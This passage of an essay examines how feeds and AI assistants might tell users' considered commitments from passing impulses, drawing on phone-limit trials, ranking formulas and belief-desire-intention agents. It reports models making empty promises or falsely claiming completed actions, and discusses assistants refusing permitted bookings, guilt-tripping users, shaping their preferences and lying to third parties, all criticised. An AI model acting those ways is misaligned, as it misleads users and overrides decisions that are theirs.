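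*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, lists several reasons for caution. The study took place early in the pandemic, the participants were volunteers, and short-video feeds have grown enormously since. The surveys also guided participants through setting limits that matched their own ideal, and offering the tool alone would probably have had less effect. Not everyone wanted to cut down, since 42 per cent had said at the outset that they used their phones the right amount.

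More recent experiments are mostly smaller and test something other than a self-set daily limit. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites a trial of One Sec, an app that makes people wait briefly when they open another app and lets them change their minds. Over six weeks, 280 participants opened the apps 57 per cent less often. Information alone seems weaker. In *A Notification Based Nudge for Handling Excessive Smartphone Use* (2025), notifications about usage cut phone time by 6 per cent for a week, but phone time rose again when the notifications stopped.

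### Asking people while they scroll

If the record of use is ambiguous, a researcher can interrupt people and ask. In *To Stop or Not to Stop*, Zheng and Choe (2026) surveyed 37 Android users over at least two weeks and collected data on 5,772 sessions. A short survey appeared while people were using their phones and asked them to rate what they should be doing on a scale from 1 ("stop") to 10 ("continue"). Zheng and Choe then compared the answer with how long the session went on. They regard phone use as a problem when people think they should stop but don't, and they suggest that software should step in only then.

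This would avoid nagging people who are happy to be on their phones or about to put them down. But it relies on their judgement at that moment, and it was the drinker's judgement that had shifted at the party. Zheng and Choe left five people out of the analysis because they had answered 10 to more than 95 per cent of the questions, which seemed to contradict their stated interest in cutting down. Perhaps these people never meant to cut down, or perhaps they did but decided each time that this was a reasonable moment for an exception. In the second case, they had the kind of conflict that a resolution is meant to settle, and a tool that waited for them to say "stop" would never have helped them.

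### How a feed scores a post

A content feed has to choose what to show next, usually without asking. Brown describes the process in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical paper on what feeds do to their users. Software first removes posts that break the platform's rules, then narrows what remains to about 500 that might interest the user. It gives each a score and finally adjusts the order, for example so that one person's posts don't fill the screen. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, quotes a simplified version of the score from Thorburn, Bengani and Stray:

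Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

"Pr" means the estimated probability, and dwell time is how many minutes the user is likely to stay on the post. Suppose Tom's feed can show him a Portuguese lesson or a quarrel between two celebrities. The probabilities in this example are invented.

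| | Like | Comment | Share | Dwell time | Clickbait | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese lesson | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.10 + 0.80 = 1.16 |
| Celebrity quarrel | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.20 + 2.00 − 1.00 = 1.60 |

The quarrel ranks first only because Tom is likely to look at it for eighteen seconds longer. Without the dwell time, it would score −0.40 and the lesson 0.36. The formula is a weighted sum, like Pettigrew's, but it adds up predicted reactions to a post rather than how much Tom would value seeing it at different times in his life. The negative terms reflect something besides his reactions, but it is the platform's view of quality rather than his own.

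The predictions rest mainly on how people with similar histories reacted to similar posts. This method may predict what people do better than what they think they should do. Zheng and Choe trained models to predict both. Data from other users helped predict how long a session would last, but the models that best predicted whether someone thought they should stop used only that person's data. The study had only 37 participants, so this is weak evidence.

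Viewers' reactions to a recommendation also affect what the recommender predicts they will like later. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform's campaign that gave extra prominence, between one and five in the morning, to videos of celebrities urging viewers to rest. Compared with a randomised control group, late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent, and use remained higher for weeks after the campaign. The researchers attribute this to many viewers liking celebrity videos but having seen few of them before. When these viewers responded to the reminders, the recommender updated its predictions and showed them more celebrities.

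### What twelve seconds of watching can't show

Brown argues that feeds of this kind work against volitional alignment, his term for acting on desires one reflectively endorses. The idea comes from Frankfurt, whose unwilling addict lacks such alignment. In Brown's example, a user scrolls past one video and watches another for twelve seconds. He may like such videos and want more, he may have been drawn in by one he considers a waste of time, he may have hated it, or he may have looked up because his spouse was talking to him. The twelve seconds alone don't distinguish these cases, and a recommender with no other data will probably offer more of the same in all of them. Brown draws on Amartya Sen's point that you can't tell by watching a smoker light up whether he is enjoying a reward or ashamed of having bought another pack. He concludes that feeds frustrate people's second-order desires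 by design.

This argument is convincing about viewing time, since pausing at a bright picture is hardly a decision. It is less convincing about behaviour in general, which includes setting a limit on Facebook and paying to keep it. Brown cites the experiment by Allcott and colleagues as evidence that people use social media more than they would choose to in advance, and most of that evidence is behavioural. So a company could learn something about its users' second-order desires by watching what they do, provided it gave weight to their rare decisions about future use as well as to the reactions they have every few seconds.

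Brown proposes giving users more control over their feeds. A platform could ask people what they want to see, let them choose an outside service to rank their posts, or let them tell a conversational program what to change. He also wants platforms to explain why users are shown particular posts, because people draw conclusions about themselves from what they see. He imagines Farah, who thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim and notices that her feed is full of posts for conservative Muslim women. She infers that she behaves like a conservative, and spends less time with her conservative relatives. But the posts may have appeared only because of her neighbourhood. Telling her "Users like you enjoyed this" would not help, because she needs to know in what respect those users are like her.

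The two proposals can lead to different results. Brown discusses Ellie House, a journalist who realised she was bisexual after streaming services kept suggesting series and playlists she had not asked for. If she had specified everything in advance, she might have learned less about herself. Brown suggests that the feed could point out the pattern and ask whether she wants more of it, so that she still gets the suggestion and makes the decision herself.

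### Feeds that follow what people ask for

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) ranked about twenty tweets per user, putting first the ones the user said they wanted to see. The resulting selection was less angry and less partisan than the one ranked by engagement. But this was a simulation, and a user who says they want to see a tweet is still reacting to that tweet, though in a more considered way.

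Newer systems start from a general description of what the user wants. *Bonsai* (2025) built feeds from intentions that people wrote in ordinary language, and tried them in interviews with 15 people. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), a language model interviewed users about why they used social media and what they wanted to avoid. The users preferred feeds based on these interviews to feeds based on their own unaided descriptions, which suggests that people's first account of what they want is often incomplete.

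Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tested a browser extension for YouTube Shorts on 15 people for ten days. All of them could tell it what they wanted to see more of or avoid. For eight of them, the extension also asked short questions during browsing, suggested new preferences and kept adjusting the feed automatically. The other seven had to remember to make any changes themselves.

| | With prompts and automatic adjustment | Without |
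|---|---|---|
| Share of feed matching what users asked to see more of | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watching time spent on it | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Times each user refined a preference, on average | 11.5 | 0.14 |

Barua and colleagues call the results suggestive because the groups were small. The comparison also doesn't show how either version would do against an ordinary feed. Still, the first group spent slightly more than a proportional share of their time on the videos they had asked for, which is some evidence against the suspicion that people ask for worthy things and then skip them. One of the seven people in the other group forgot the extension existed, which supports Brown's own worry that people ignore the controls they are given.

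But most of the requests were easy to live up to, such as Beatles history or the Champions League, and people often made them in response to something on the screen. Few requests concerned compulsive use or the pace of viewing. The researchers also found no significant difference between the groups for things people had asked to avoid. Plans probably conflict most with temptation when people are trying to avoid something, so the study provides the least evidence about the hardest cases.

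A control that takes effect instantly may not help with those cases either. *SwitchTube* (2026) tested an app with 46 people, most of them heavy YouTube users. One mode hid recommendations and the other showed them. Such a switch lets people indicate what they came for, but someone who hides recommendations at eight o'clock can bring them back at nine. The limits in the 2020 experiment at least made people wait until the next day to change them.

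Much larger trials are possible. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), 9,386 people kept a browser extension installed for at least a week, and it altered the Facebook, X or Reddit feeds of most of them. However, the researchers, not the users, chose the aim, which was to reduce polarisation.

### When someone asks for lessons and skips them

Suppose that on New Year's Day Tom tells his feed to show him Portuguese lessons and no celebrity quarrels. By March he skips nearly every lesson and watches any quarrel that gets through. A feed that scored posts by his reactions would drop the lessons, while one that followed his request would keep showing them, possibly for years. Both could be wrong, because his request also reflected a single moment.

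A user who chooses Portuguese lessons for his feed but watches gossip may have decided to learn the language and be tempted every evening. He may also aspire to speak it without having decided to learn, or have picked lessons from a list because they sounded better than gossip. Or he may have decided to learn and since given up the plan. His viewing history could be identical in all four cases, but he has a plan for the feed to support only in the first.

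Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted reliable news but engaged with unreliable posts. To discourage socially approved answers, the researchers asked participants to design a news feed for an imaginary person. Participants chose more reliable posts than an engagement-based feed would have shown, and were more satisfied with the result. This may well help, but people can think that someone else ought to read reliable news without having decided to read it themselves. The study also left out anyone whose stated preferences matched their behavior, so it can't show how common the gap is.

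In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) think that no amount of preference data can settle such questions alone, because a record of choices mixes values with impulses, addictions and social pressure. Economists can exclude choices made under distorting conditions, but they need some further view about which conditions distort. Even deciding which questions to ask requires an idea of what to look for. Edelman and colleagues are looking for values, but the same holds for commitments. The planning theory suggests looking at whether Tom keeps at learning Portuguese and arranges other things around it, which he need not do if he only wishes he could speak it.

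| Evidence | If Tom is committed | If it is an aspiration | If it was the approved answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps he takes elsewhere | He books a class or keeps an evening free | He saves lessons for later | None |
| A restriction he can't lift at once | He may well accept one, if it would help | He likes the idea but puts it off | He accepts it if someone is watching |
| The same question, asked privately and neutrally | Same answer | Same answer | Different answer |
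| What he does after a bad week | He starts again or changes the method | He still hopes to learn one day | Nothing |

No single row is decisive. Someone with a strong will may refuse the restriction because he doesn't need it, and someone who made up his mind this morning has had no time to produce evidence. Several rows together can be fairly persuasive, as in the 2020 experiment. Allcott and colleagues knew of research suggesting that people sometimes take up commitment devices to please the experimenter, or more or less at random. They replied that their participants had repeatedly set and kept limits over twelve weeks, that the value people placed on payments for cutting down also suggested self-control problems, and that people who used the limits were more likely to report such problems in surveys. Someone who only wanted to look good could have produced one of these results, but would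 have been less likely to produce all three.

The evidence in the table does not show whether Tom has given up his plan. If he deletes his request at midnight, halfway through a quarrel, he may be reconsidering or merely giving in. A feed could hold the change until morning, as the limits did, and let him reverse it. If he meant it, the delay would do him little harm. The case is harder if he never deletes the request but watches fewer lessons each month. He may have drifted from his plan, as Parfit's nobleman may have drifted from his socialism, or he may still intend to carry it out and be failing. A request that expired after three months, like a Dutch directive with an expiry date, would at least give him an occasion to say which is true.

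A company could look for other evidence that Tom still wants to learn Portuguese, such as a language class in his calendar or a dictionary among his purchases, but this would require watching him much more closely than he may have agreed to. As *Bonsai* points out, platforms funded by advertising also have a strong incentive to maximise engagement, and so to read every skipped lesson as a change of mind. Asking Tom would be easier and less intrusive. The possible answers should include "I still want to learn, but I get sidetracked" and "I've stopped learning Portuguese", worded so that neither sounds like the right one.

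## An assistant that keeps track of its user's commitments

Tom's feed only chooses the next video. An AI assistant that manages someone's calendar and email makes arrangements with other people, so it can do more harm by confusing a passing wish with a plan. AI researchers have modelled intentions since the 1980s, but mostly the machine's intentions rather than the user's.

### Intentions in machines

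The 1988 paper by Bratman, Israel and Pollack on agents with limited resources helped start research on belief-desire-intention systems. Such a system keeps separate records of what it takes to be true, what it is trying to achieve and what it has settled on doing. In *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, Rao and Georgeff use the example of Phil, a member of the House of Representatives who could run for re-election, run for the Senate or retire. His beliefs include all three possibilities, but his goals leave out retirement, which he doesn't take seriously. He then compares the House and the Senate by their probabilities and payoffs, and his intentions include only the option that comes out best. Each step cuts branches from a tree of possible futures, which leaves less to think about later.

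A system that never reconsidered its intentions would carry on with plans that no longer made sense, while one that reconsidered them constantly would get little done. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) compared these extremes in Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores points by filling holes with tiles while holes appear and disappear. "Bold" agents finished each plan before reconsidering, and "cautious" agents reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, but cautious agents tended to overtake them when it changed fast, because they noticed sooner that a hole had disappeared.

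In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, with fourteen degrees of commitment and eleven rates of change. Her agents ignored new options that conflicted with their plans, unless an option looked important enough to trigger an override. The most committed agent outscored the least committed one at every rate. The advantage was largest at moderate rates and was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest. Agents in a slow world have plenty of time to think, so commitment saves them little, while those in a very fast world are more likely to miss something valuable when they ignore an option.

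*Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) looks more closely at how a machine should store and revise its intentions, starting with the example of Bobby, a household robot. The first version of Bobby drops whatever it is doing when it gets a new order, so it sets out for beer, turns back to clean the house and finishes neither task. The second leaves everything to the last moment and finds the shop shut. The third schedules its tasks but can't reschedule them. When someone tells it at noon to clean the house, it misses its two o'clock shopping trip, so there is no dinner.

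Van Zee and colleagues propose a database of a robot's beliefs and dated intentions. The database has to stay coherent, meaning that the robot believes it could carry out all its intentions together. Suppose the robot, Bobby, intends to buy both groceries and cleaning equipment but has money for only one. Its intentions would be coherent if it could rob a bank between the two purchases, and the database might, strangely, imply that it will commit the robbery.

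Bobby takes orders from several people, but its database stores only its own intentions. It doesn't record whether the person who ordered dinner has decided to eat at home more often or was just hungry. A personal assistant would need to record that too.

### A call on Thursday

In September, Joanna tells her assistant to keep her Thursday evenings free for her seven-year-old son, Ben. On a Thursday in November, a client suggests a call at six, and she tells the assistant to book it.

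The simplest rule is to obey the latest request. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, took roughly this approach, with a user's later instruction superseding an earlier one that it contradicts. This works well within a conversation, where someone who asks for a short answer and then a long one should get the long one. The rule also respects Joanna's right to decide how she spends her evening. But she may have forgotten that today is Thursday, and the rule doesn't settle what the assistant should do next week. If her new request replaces the old one, other people can now book any of her Thursdays. If it replaces the old one for a single evening, the assistant needs some way to tell an exception from a change of plan.

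The assistant could instead average Joanna's past and present preferences. Suppose in September she valued a free Thursday at 9 and a work call at 3, and she now values them at 5 and 8. With equal weights, the free evening scores 7 and the call 5.5. If her present preferences get four-fifths of the weight, the call scores 7 and the free evening 5.8. As in Aneri's case, the result depends on the weights, and the assistant would also have to estimate all four figures. Averaging could also lead the assistant to choose a compromise she has never wanted, such as protecting every other Thursday.

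A third possibility is for the assistant to enforce the September instruction and refuse to book the call. But Joanna never asked anyone to override her later decisions. Even when patients do ask to be treated over their future refusals, the law requires assessments and hearings, because illness may leave them unable to decide, whereas Joanna is only busy.

The assistant can instead treat what she said in September as a commitment that stands until she withdraws it, which she can do at any time.

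| Rule | This Thursday | Later Thursdays |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the latest request | Book the call | Unclear |
| Average her preferences | Depends on the weights | Depends on the weights |
| Enforce the earlier instruction | Refuse | Keep them free, even if she has changed her mind |
| Treat it as a commitment | Mention the clash, then do what she says | Keep them free unless she changes the plan |

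### Writing it down

When Joanna gives her instruction, the assistant may reply that it will keep her Thursdays free, but it can't do that if it has neither memory between conversations nor access to her calendar. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses its title to mean promises of later action that nothing in the system can carry out. The researchers tested language models on 293 requests to do things such as remind the user about the rent or remember a shellfish allergy. When four fairly small open models had no tools and no information about when they would run, 45.9 per cent of their responses failed, usually by promising something impossible or claiming to have done it already. The figure for GPT-6.1 Sol, a leading model, was 4.4 per cent, though that model also judged the responses, including its own.

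GPT-6.1 Sol did well mainly by declining or asking questions. Even with the right tool available, every model sometimes made a promise and didn't use the tool. Telling the open models what they could and couldn't do between messages cut their failures nearly in half when the task was impossible, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Checking each reply and rewriting the faulty ones worked better. The figures may not match everyday use, because Tang and colleagues wrote over half the requests themselves after finding that people rarely ask chatbots to do something later.

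An empty promise could leave Joanna worse off than a refusal would, because she would stop guarding her Thursdays herself. So the assistant should save the commitment and show her the saved entry.

It also needs to know what the commitment covers. Joanna may not have considered school holidays, or a call after Ben has gone to bed. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that people often can't answer such questions until they have learned more. In the study, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater and answered questions about ten features, such as neckline and material. Everyone asked for examples or an explanation at least once. They stated a preference 85 per cent of the time after getting examples, and 75 per cent of the time after getting an explanation.

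Assistants are still poor at this kind of help. Saracay and colleagues built a test in which simulated shoppers learn what they want through conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3 per cent of the time when it had the shopper's full preferences from the start, but after five rounds of conversation the shopper ended up with the right item 27.6 per cent of the time. None of the five models tested exceeded 56 per cent on any type of product in these conversations.

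This suggests that Joanna's assistant should offer her a few cases to react to, such as a call at half past eight. But each simulated shopper has a particular item in mind from the start and never changes or forgets a preference, whereas Joanna's plan may neither include nor exclude the school holidays until she decides.

The assistant should also record why Joanna wants her Thursdays free. A calendar block leaves out the reason, as do the bare records of choices that Edelman and colleagues criticise. The block would stop her from accepting a ticket to Ben's school concert on a Thursday, even though she wanted the evening free for things like that.

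| Entry | Joanna's record |
|---|---|
| Decision | Keep Thursday evenings free for Ben |
| Scope | 5 to 8.30, in term time |
| Reason, in her words | "He's at his dad's at weekends and I miss the ordinary evenings" |
| Depends on | Ben being at home on Thursdays |
| Whose idea | Joanna's; the assistant suggested 8.30 |
| Exceptions | None so far |
| Next review | Christmas |

The record contains private details about a child, so Joanna should be able to read, correct and delete it.

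### An exception or a revision

Most of the time the record works as a filter, as in Pollack's experiments. If a colleague asks for a meeting on any evening next week, the assistant offers the other evenings without asking Joanna. The assistant also needs something like Pollack's override. If a client writes that the contract will be lost unless they speak tonight, the assistant should show Joanna the message instead of turning the client down. The filter applies to the assistant's own suggestions and shouldn't block what Joanna asks for.

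When she asks for the call at six, the assistant can say that this is one of the Thursdays she is keeping for Ben, and ask whether she wants to make an exception or change the plan. It should ask only when there is a real clash. In the theoretical paper *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026), who works at an AI company, imagines an assistant that notices an urgent warning at work, some messages about a school event and a sign that its user hasn't moved for hours. If it interrupts the user three times, it has failed, even though it noticed everything. Ferreira thinks an assistant has to decide whether to act, ask, wait or say nothing, as well as how to carry out a task.

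If Joanna says the call is an exception, the assistant books it, notes the date, and keeps next Thursday free. If she says she is changing the plan, perhaps by moving Ben's evening to Wednesday or dropping the arrangement, it books the call and updates the record. If she had forgotten what day it was, it can offer the client Friday. If she says "just book it", the assistant should do so without asking again. It can treat the call as an exception, because that changes less of what she decided, and tell her that next Thursday is still free.

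*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that even a clever assistant could work out the answer from her behaviour. The researchers asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, and analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers to the repeated questions 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult.

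The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session to see how much weight the person gave to factors such as drinking, dependent children or the years of life a transplant would add. Some people relied on fewer factors as time went on. They may have been getting tired or have worked out what they thought mattered most. An assistant should ignore changes caused by fatigue and respect considered ones, but Keswani and colleagues could not tell them apart from the choices alone. They conclude that systems will need to learn people's reasons too.

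The researchers also trained a separate network on each person's choices. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and fitted models were both relatively unstable than for people who were stable in both. The study asked members of the public which imaginary patients should get a kidney, whereas Joanna is a mother with plans in her calendar. Still, if people often answer the same question differently within two weeks, one booked call is weak evidence that she has given up her Thursdays.

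Several calls are better evidence, though they don't settle the matter. If she makes four exceptions in six weeks, she may, like Tom with his Portuguese, have drifted from the plan or be failing to keep it. The assistant could ask her which on a quiet Sunday. If work keeps getting in the way, the assistant can offer to tell clients in advance that she is unavailable.

She might also want a stricter rule, such as requiring a day's notice before any work call on a Thursday. This resembles the phone limits that take a day to change, and the assistant could reasonably agree to it if she can still bypass it in an emergency.

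### What she would endorse later

Some people will think the assistant should do more than ask, because it should serve Joanna's long-term interests. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models seems to support reminding her about Ben, but hardly refusing to book her call. It warns that technology can serve people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests, and it says that whether a person's reliance on Claude is acceptable depends partly on whether they would endorse it on reflection. But it also tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions that are theirs to make.

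An appeal to what she would endorse on reflection also has to say when she does the reflecting. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, give a definite answer. They treat a person's preferences as something that changes partly because of the assistant, and propose to judge the whole path of events from the preferences the person has at the end. Their condition is

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where *τ* is the path, including how the person's preferences changed, *θ_T* is the person's preferences at the final time *T*, *D* measures how dissatisfied the person then is with the path, and *ε* is the most dissatisfaction the designers will allow.

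If *T* is Friday morning, Joanna may be pleased to have kept her client. If *T* is the day Ben leaves home, she may wish she had taken fewer calls. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the verdict depends on the time chosen, and suggest that a period could be used instead of a single moment. That period would still need a start and an end. Bratman faced a similar question about whose later regret counts, but he could at least appeal to the plan itself to answer it.

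The path could also shape the final preferences. If six months of evening calls turn Joanna into someone who cares mainly about work, she may look back on them with satisfaction. Kanwal and Tran therefore add other conditions, including one that limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, long-term commitments and values. In their example, someone takes on more work to support their family, until the work undermines the family. They suggest revising the goal so that it serves the commitment again, which seems right. But their formula measures only the amount of conflict, so an assistant could reduce it just as well by weakening Joanna's attachment to her Thursdays.

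*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues, argues that preferences represent people's values poorly, and that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. For a personal assistant, we might start from what we expect of a good human secretary, who would mention Ben once and then book the call. A secretary who refused to book it would be overstepping, and so would one who tried to make the user feel guilty about disappointing Ben.

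The assistant can therefore be paternalistic without refusing anything. A reminder that plays on guilt, or that Joanna has to dismiss three times, puts pressure on her to keep a plan she is entitled to change. The assistant would also presume too much if it noticed she had kept several Thursdays free and began to defend them as a commitment. It can ask whether she wants to make them a regular arrangement, but until she says so, she has made no commitment for it to enforce or even remind her of.

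Recording a commitment doesn't oblige the assistant to help with it. If someone resolves to live on 500 calories a day, a sensible assistant won't remind them to skip dinner. It has its own reasons to refuse and shouldn't pretend they come from the user's plans.

### Two commitments at once

Suppose Joanna has also told the assistant that this client comes first until a contract is signed. Her two commitments conflict on Thursday at six, and the assistant has no record of which matters more. Obeying the latest request would favour whichever she happened to mention last. Van Zee and colleagues' test of coherence would show that something had to change, but not what to change.

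The assistant can first look for a way to keep both commitments. Because it knows the scope of each, it can see that a call at half past eight would do, or that the client might accept Friday morning. If nothing works, it should remind her of both commitments and let her choose. Like Sartre's student, she may be unable to rank them, but she can still decide. If she says the client comes first this time, the assistant shouldn't infer that clients come before Ben in general.

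Some conflicts also involve what Joanna owes to other people. She may have promised Ben a film tonight. If the assistant knows about the promise, it can mention it, but Joanna should decide whether to ask him to wait. The assistant certainly shouldn't keep both commitments by telling the client that Joanna is ill, which would be a version of what van Zee's bank-robbing robot did.

### Records that go out of date

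An assistant that gives too much weight to what Joanna wanted in September could hold her back. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) simulated 1,000 people, each with an assistant that tracked a moving average of that person's past values. The values that best fit the surrounding society kept changing. People learned from their surroundings, but their assistants also pulled them towards that average. The stronger the pull, the further people fell behind the changes in society and the less utility they got.

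For one person and a steady rate of change, the distance by which the person lags behind is

lag = v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

where *v* is how fast the best values move, *α* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *λ* is how quickly it updates its picture and *w* is how quickly the person learns from their surroundings. With the study's standard settings (*v* = 0.002, *α* = 0.1, *λ* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05), the lag is 0.08. With no pull from the assistant it would be 0.04. If the assistant updates five times as fast, the lag falls to 0.048.

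The person may not notice the problem. The distance between the person's values and the assistant's picture of them is *v*/*λ*, or 0.02 with the standard settings, however strong the pull is. So the person and the assistant can agree closely while both are out of date, which the researchers call a trust trap.

These results follow largely from how the simulation defines utility. It assumes there is always a best set of values and that people do better the closer they are to it, so anything that slows them down necessarily lowers their utility. If everyone in Joanna's firm started taking calls in the evening, the simulation would count her as better off if she adapted. She might reply that she made her plan precisely so that she wouldn't adapt. Tomašev and colleagues themselves say that resisting social change can sometimes be a moral necessity.

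The simulated assistant also works more like a tally of selves than like Joanna's record. It averages the values a person has had and pulls the person towards the result. Nobody can tell it that something has changed, whereas Joanna can end her commitment in a sentence. The simulation is still a good warning about assistants that build a profile of their users and never ask them about it.

Review dates help, and so does noting what a plan depends on. Van Zee and colleagues let a robot assume that the conditions for its plans will hold until it learns otherwise. If Bobby intends to cook because friends are coming, and they cancel, the robot should drop the intention. Joanna's plan assumes that Ben is at home on Thursdays. If he joins a football club that trains that evening, the assistant has a reason to raise this with her at once. But it should ask her before it deletes anything, because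 she might want to take him to training and stay to watch.

### Plans the assistant helped to write

In the example so far, keeping Thursdays free was Joanna's own idea. Suppose instead that she told the assistant in September that she felt stretched. It proposed "protected family time, no exceptions" and offered to save this as a commitment, and she said that sounded good. When she asks for the call in November, it tells her that she is committed to making no exceptions. The assistant chose that wording, but now gives it the authority of a decision she made herself.

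There is evidence of this kind of influence. Tomašev and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted their views on policy. Kanwal and Tran add that asking people what they want can change what they want, and in their theory they distinguish what an assistant does from how it presents the options. If Joanna's assistant had first offered her a choice between a fixed evening and a few free hours somewhere in the week, she might have made a different plan.

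Kanwal and Tran would limit how far an assistant may shift a person's preferences from what they would have been without it. Suppose Joanna would have gone on wanting ten hours a week with Ben, but with the assistant she comes to want nine, then eight, seven and six over four weeks. The gaps of 1, 2, 3 and 4 hours add up to 10. This total would pass a limit of 8 in the fourth week, even though each gap would be within a separate weekly limit of 5. However, nobody can observe what Joanna would have wanted without the assistant, and Kanwal and Tran leave open how to choose the comparison and set the limits. They also recognise that a person's existing preferences may be harmful, so staying close to them isn't always best.

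Disregarding every plan that the assistant helped with would be too strict. As with the man the dealer conditioned, it matters more whether Joanna could question the suggestion when she accepted it, and whether she still can. The assistant could give her more than one option, explain what each would rule out, and ask her to put her choice in her own words. It could treat the result as provisional for a month and then ask whether she wants to keep it. It should also record whose idea each part was, so that in November it can tell her "I suggested no exceptions, and you agreed", which is easier for her to dispute than "you are committed".

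Asking Joanna to confirm the plan later only partly protects her if the same assistant words the question. The assistant might also have been built to favour certain plans. Ferreira distinguishes the person an assistant acts for from its owner, who keeps it running and can shut it down. A company that earned more from heavier use of its assistant might prefer commitments that needed daily check-ins. Joanna would have some protection if she could take the record to another assistant, or to a friend who knows her and Ben, and ask whether it sounds like her.

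She may decide that it doesn't. Perhaps she liked the idea of protected family time but never thought of it as a rule, and would happily take a call while Ben is in the bath. The assistant should then rewrite the entry, or delete it if she prefers, and book the call.
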